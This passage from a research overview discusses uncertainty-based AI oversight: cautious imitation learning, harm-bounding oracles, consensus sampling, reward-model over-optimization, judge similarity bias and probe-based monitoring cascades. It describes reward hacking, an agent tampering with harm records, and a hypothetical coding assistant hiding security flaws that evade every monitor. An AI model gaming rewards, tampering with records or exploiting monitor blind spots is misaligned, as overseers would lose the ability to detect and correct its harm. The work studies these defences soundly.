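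4. More evidence rules out wrong models, so the system asks less often over time.

The second step follows from the first by logic alone, so most of the risk is in the first. Three proposals turn versions of this argument into algorithms with proofs.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that tries to imitate a human demonstrator. The program considers many models of the demonstrator and updates each one's posterior probability as it watches. It ranks the models by this probability and treats one as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total for that model and all those ranked above it. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator instead.

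For example, if one plausible model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the minimums are 0.8 and 0.1, so the program requests help the remaining 10% of the time. If the second model instead assigns 0.1 and 0.9, both minimums are 0.1, so the program requests help 80% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues proved that requests for help become rare and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the program. These results require one of the models to match the demonstrator exactly, which the researchers accept is unrealistic in many settings. The results also require α to be well below the prior probability of the true model, which nobody normally knows.

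A small α makes the program safer but loosens the limit on how often it asks for help. In a toy example, the program learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over about 12,000 requests, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely, and that sum could never exceed 32,768, the number of time steps in the example.

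### Bounding the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to predictions of harm. Before an AI agent acts, a separate system estimates the chance of harm under each theory of how the world works, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and an action's chance of causing harm is 1%, 2% and 60% under them, respectively. The weighted average is 4.2%, so the action would be allowed under a 5% limit. But if the least likely theory is true, the chance of harm is 60%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate from any plausible theory, with the same definition of plausible. If α is 0.04, the third theory is included and the system blocks the action. If α is 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the estimate falls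 to 2%.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate never falls below the true chance of harm, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory must therefore be among those the system considers, and developers again need some idea of its prior probability.

In a simulated test of the method, an agent chose among ten options and learned which gave the most reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the system blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a system using the weighted average, which could also prevent explosions if its limit was strict enough. The game therefore gives little evidence that the more cautious rule is worth its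 extra computation.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. The data can't distinguish them while the records are accurate, so a small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the system can block the first attempt to tamper. They leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

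### Sampling only where models overlap

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do not need posterior probabilities. Their method combines k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output from it and looks up the probability that every model gives to that output. It then accepts the output with probability

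(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models give an output probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, it has an 83% chance of acceptance, because the probabilities are similar. With probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, the chance is only 0.7%.

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If each of the two safe models produces an unsafe output one time in a million and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the risk can add up over many prompts. If all the models are unsafe on a prompt, the method gives no protection.

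How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by adding up the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% after ten rounds. But even safe language models may barely overlap on long text, since each spreads its probability over a huge number of wordings. The method would then abstain almost every time. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a payment, because two models that make the same decision overlap completely.

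In a small test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the test did not cover the method's main difficulty, which is imperfect overlap between safe sources.

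*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variation that abstains less often. When every round fails, it flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected outputs. This makes the system more useful, but it can return outputs that the models' agreement did not support.

All three proposals work only if at least one model in the set is right or safe, and adding more language models doesn't guarantee that. The earlier results on shared error showed that language models can agree because they all failed to learn the same thing.

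### Reward models as a practical test

Reward models can be used to test what happens when training or selection exploits a signal's mistakes. A reward model estimates how much people would like each answer. Developers either train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates.

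Researchers call it over-optimization when a reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has started to fall. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. After too much training on one small reward model's scores, a language model answered a question about generous companies by repeating phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The small reward model scored the answer 7.1, while a larger one that stood in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

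In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. The table shows how these methods can favor different answers.

| Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
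| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The average favors the first answer, although only one reward model rates it highly. The other two rules favor the second.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimization with either cautious rule. The plain average led to over-optimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited its performance.

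These results may not hold up as well with human feedback. A larger reward model supplied all the labels and evaluated the results, and the wrong labels were random. Human ratings can be wrong in consistent ways, which would cause similar errors in all five reward models.

*Helping or Herding?*, which used human ratings, reached a less hopeful conclusion. In one test, language models wrote 64 summaries of a post, a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

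Even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, they all shared some errors. In the human ratings for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training on the ensemble's scores, the assistant used lists in about half its answers. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded overall quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree mostly about answers near the boundary between good and bad. Training can push answers far from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models make the same mistake.

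A later proof fits this finding. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training a language model on the scores of enough reward models approaches the best possible result if their errors average out to zero. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to what their biased average score rewards.

### Cheaper and Bayesian reward models

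Several researchers have looked for ways to get the benefits of an ensemble with fewer resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one shared model with three small output layers did about as well as three separate reward models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted over-optimization better than ensembles of output layers. Neither design can remove errors that come from the shared model.

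Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used the Laplace approximation instead. They applied it to the adapter weights of a small reward model, which gave each score a variance, and then subtracted a multiple of that variance:

cautious reward = predicted reward − k × variance

The Laplace method reduced over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. Ensembles also did much better than a single reward model, and applying the Laplace method to each ensemble member improved the results further. The two methods could plausibly complement each other, because the Laplace variance can be high for an unfamiliar answer even when every member gives it the same score. The variance may help less with lists, since the ratings data already contained many of them. These tests used a larger reward model in place of people, so they do not show whether the Laplace method catches consistent errors in human ratings.

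*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a probability distribution over the reward from a few examples in its prompt, so users can change what it rewards without retraining it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines models trained on a fixed dataset with a penalty that keeps them close to a reference model. It reports that models trained with a stronger penalty exploited the reward more when training continued on their own outputs, although developers might expect a stronger penalty to make this later training safer. Three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, supplied both the reward and the measure of uncertainty.

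Any signal can become unreliable when developers use it as a training target, because a model can learn to improve the score without fixing the problem.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Overseers who can't read every output may ask another language model to judge them. This works less well if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this using a score for how similar two models are:

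similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. They would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

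Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

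After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, so a preference for accurate models does not fully explain the effect. The effect also appeared across model families, so choosing a judge from another company is not enough to avoid it. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, which agrees with the earlier results on errors across companies.

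Differences between models also helped when a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model usually improved more when its original predictions were less like the smaller model's. All these results are correlations, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Overseers still have good reason to check how often a judge and the model it monitors make the same mistakes before relying on the judge.

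### Probes as a first filter

The main advantage of a probe is that it takes so little computation that an overseer can run it on every output. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes, which reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, took about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, trained on activations from Llama 3.3 70B as it read conversations written by GPT-4o, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with a chatbot. They performed about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Correctness probes often transfer less well to new kinds of questions. One likely reason is that a conversation's text usually shows how much is at stake, while the text of an answer may not show whether it is right.

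The results probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the test ones, and the researchers removed those it labelled ambiguous. The probes also reacted to individual words. One flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request for help with "responsible money laundering". Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance, so overseers could retrain it on their own reviews.

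McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe scores every case, a language model also scores some of them, and the two scores are averaged where both exist. The cascade did better than the probe or the language model alone, except with the largest language model. Running a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on every case did no better than a cascade that ran it on only 40%.

Their rule for choosing which cases to check would need to change for most real systems. It selected the cases closest to the median probe score, which makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, as in their tests. But if 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, nearly all the actions around the median would be clearly harmless, so overseers should send the actions with the highest scores to the second monitor instead.

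Suppose the probe sends its 200 highest-scoring actions, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones, to the second monitor, which chooses 50 of them for people to review. The second monitor then has to check only a fifth of the actions, but neither it nor the reviewers will see the two harmful actions that the probe missed.

Disagreement could work well in the second stage. Comparing each action with the choices of four other models would take 4,000 extra runs for all 1,000 actions, but only 800 for the 200 that the probe flagged. McKenzie and colleagues did not test an ensemble in this role. For now, the evidence supports using probes to select actions for further review by a second monitor whose mistakes differ from those of the monitored model.

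### Harm without uncertainty

A model can do harm without being uncertain, as it might when giving a criminal accurate instructions. Kalai and colleagues mention three common categories of risk from AI: people misusing it, the system failing to capture what people want, and the system pursuing other goals "despite 'understanding'" what they want. Uncertainty is most relevant to the second. For example, a model that is unsure which files a user wants to delete may show signs of it, and asking the user would help.

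Suppose a coding assistant has learned to add a hidden security flaw to programs that otherwise work. A correctness probe trained on whether programs pass their tests could rate the code as very likely to be correct. Repeated samples could all contain the flaw, as could samples from other copies of the assistant with the same training. None of these signals would give a warning, because the assistant is doing what it learned to do.

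A model with different training might give the flawed code a much lower probability, and consensus sampling uses this kind of difference. But that model might also give harmless code a low probability because its style is unusual. Disagreement can show that one model behaves differently from the others, but not why, and it can't reveal a harmful behavior that all of them have learned.

Overseers therefore need to spend some of their reviews on actions that no uncertainty signal has flagged. A probe for high stakes can help choose these actions, since a large payment deserves a check even if the model is confident about it. Random checks show how many harmful actions the signals miss. If overseers using signal A spent 40 reviews on its highest scores, they would find about ten harmful actions instead of 12. Ten random checks among the other 960 actions would find a harmful one only about one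 time in ten. But if the system took 1,000 such actions every day, those checks would find about nine harmful actions in three months, which the overseers could use to estimate how many others they had missed.
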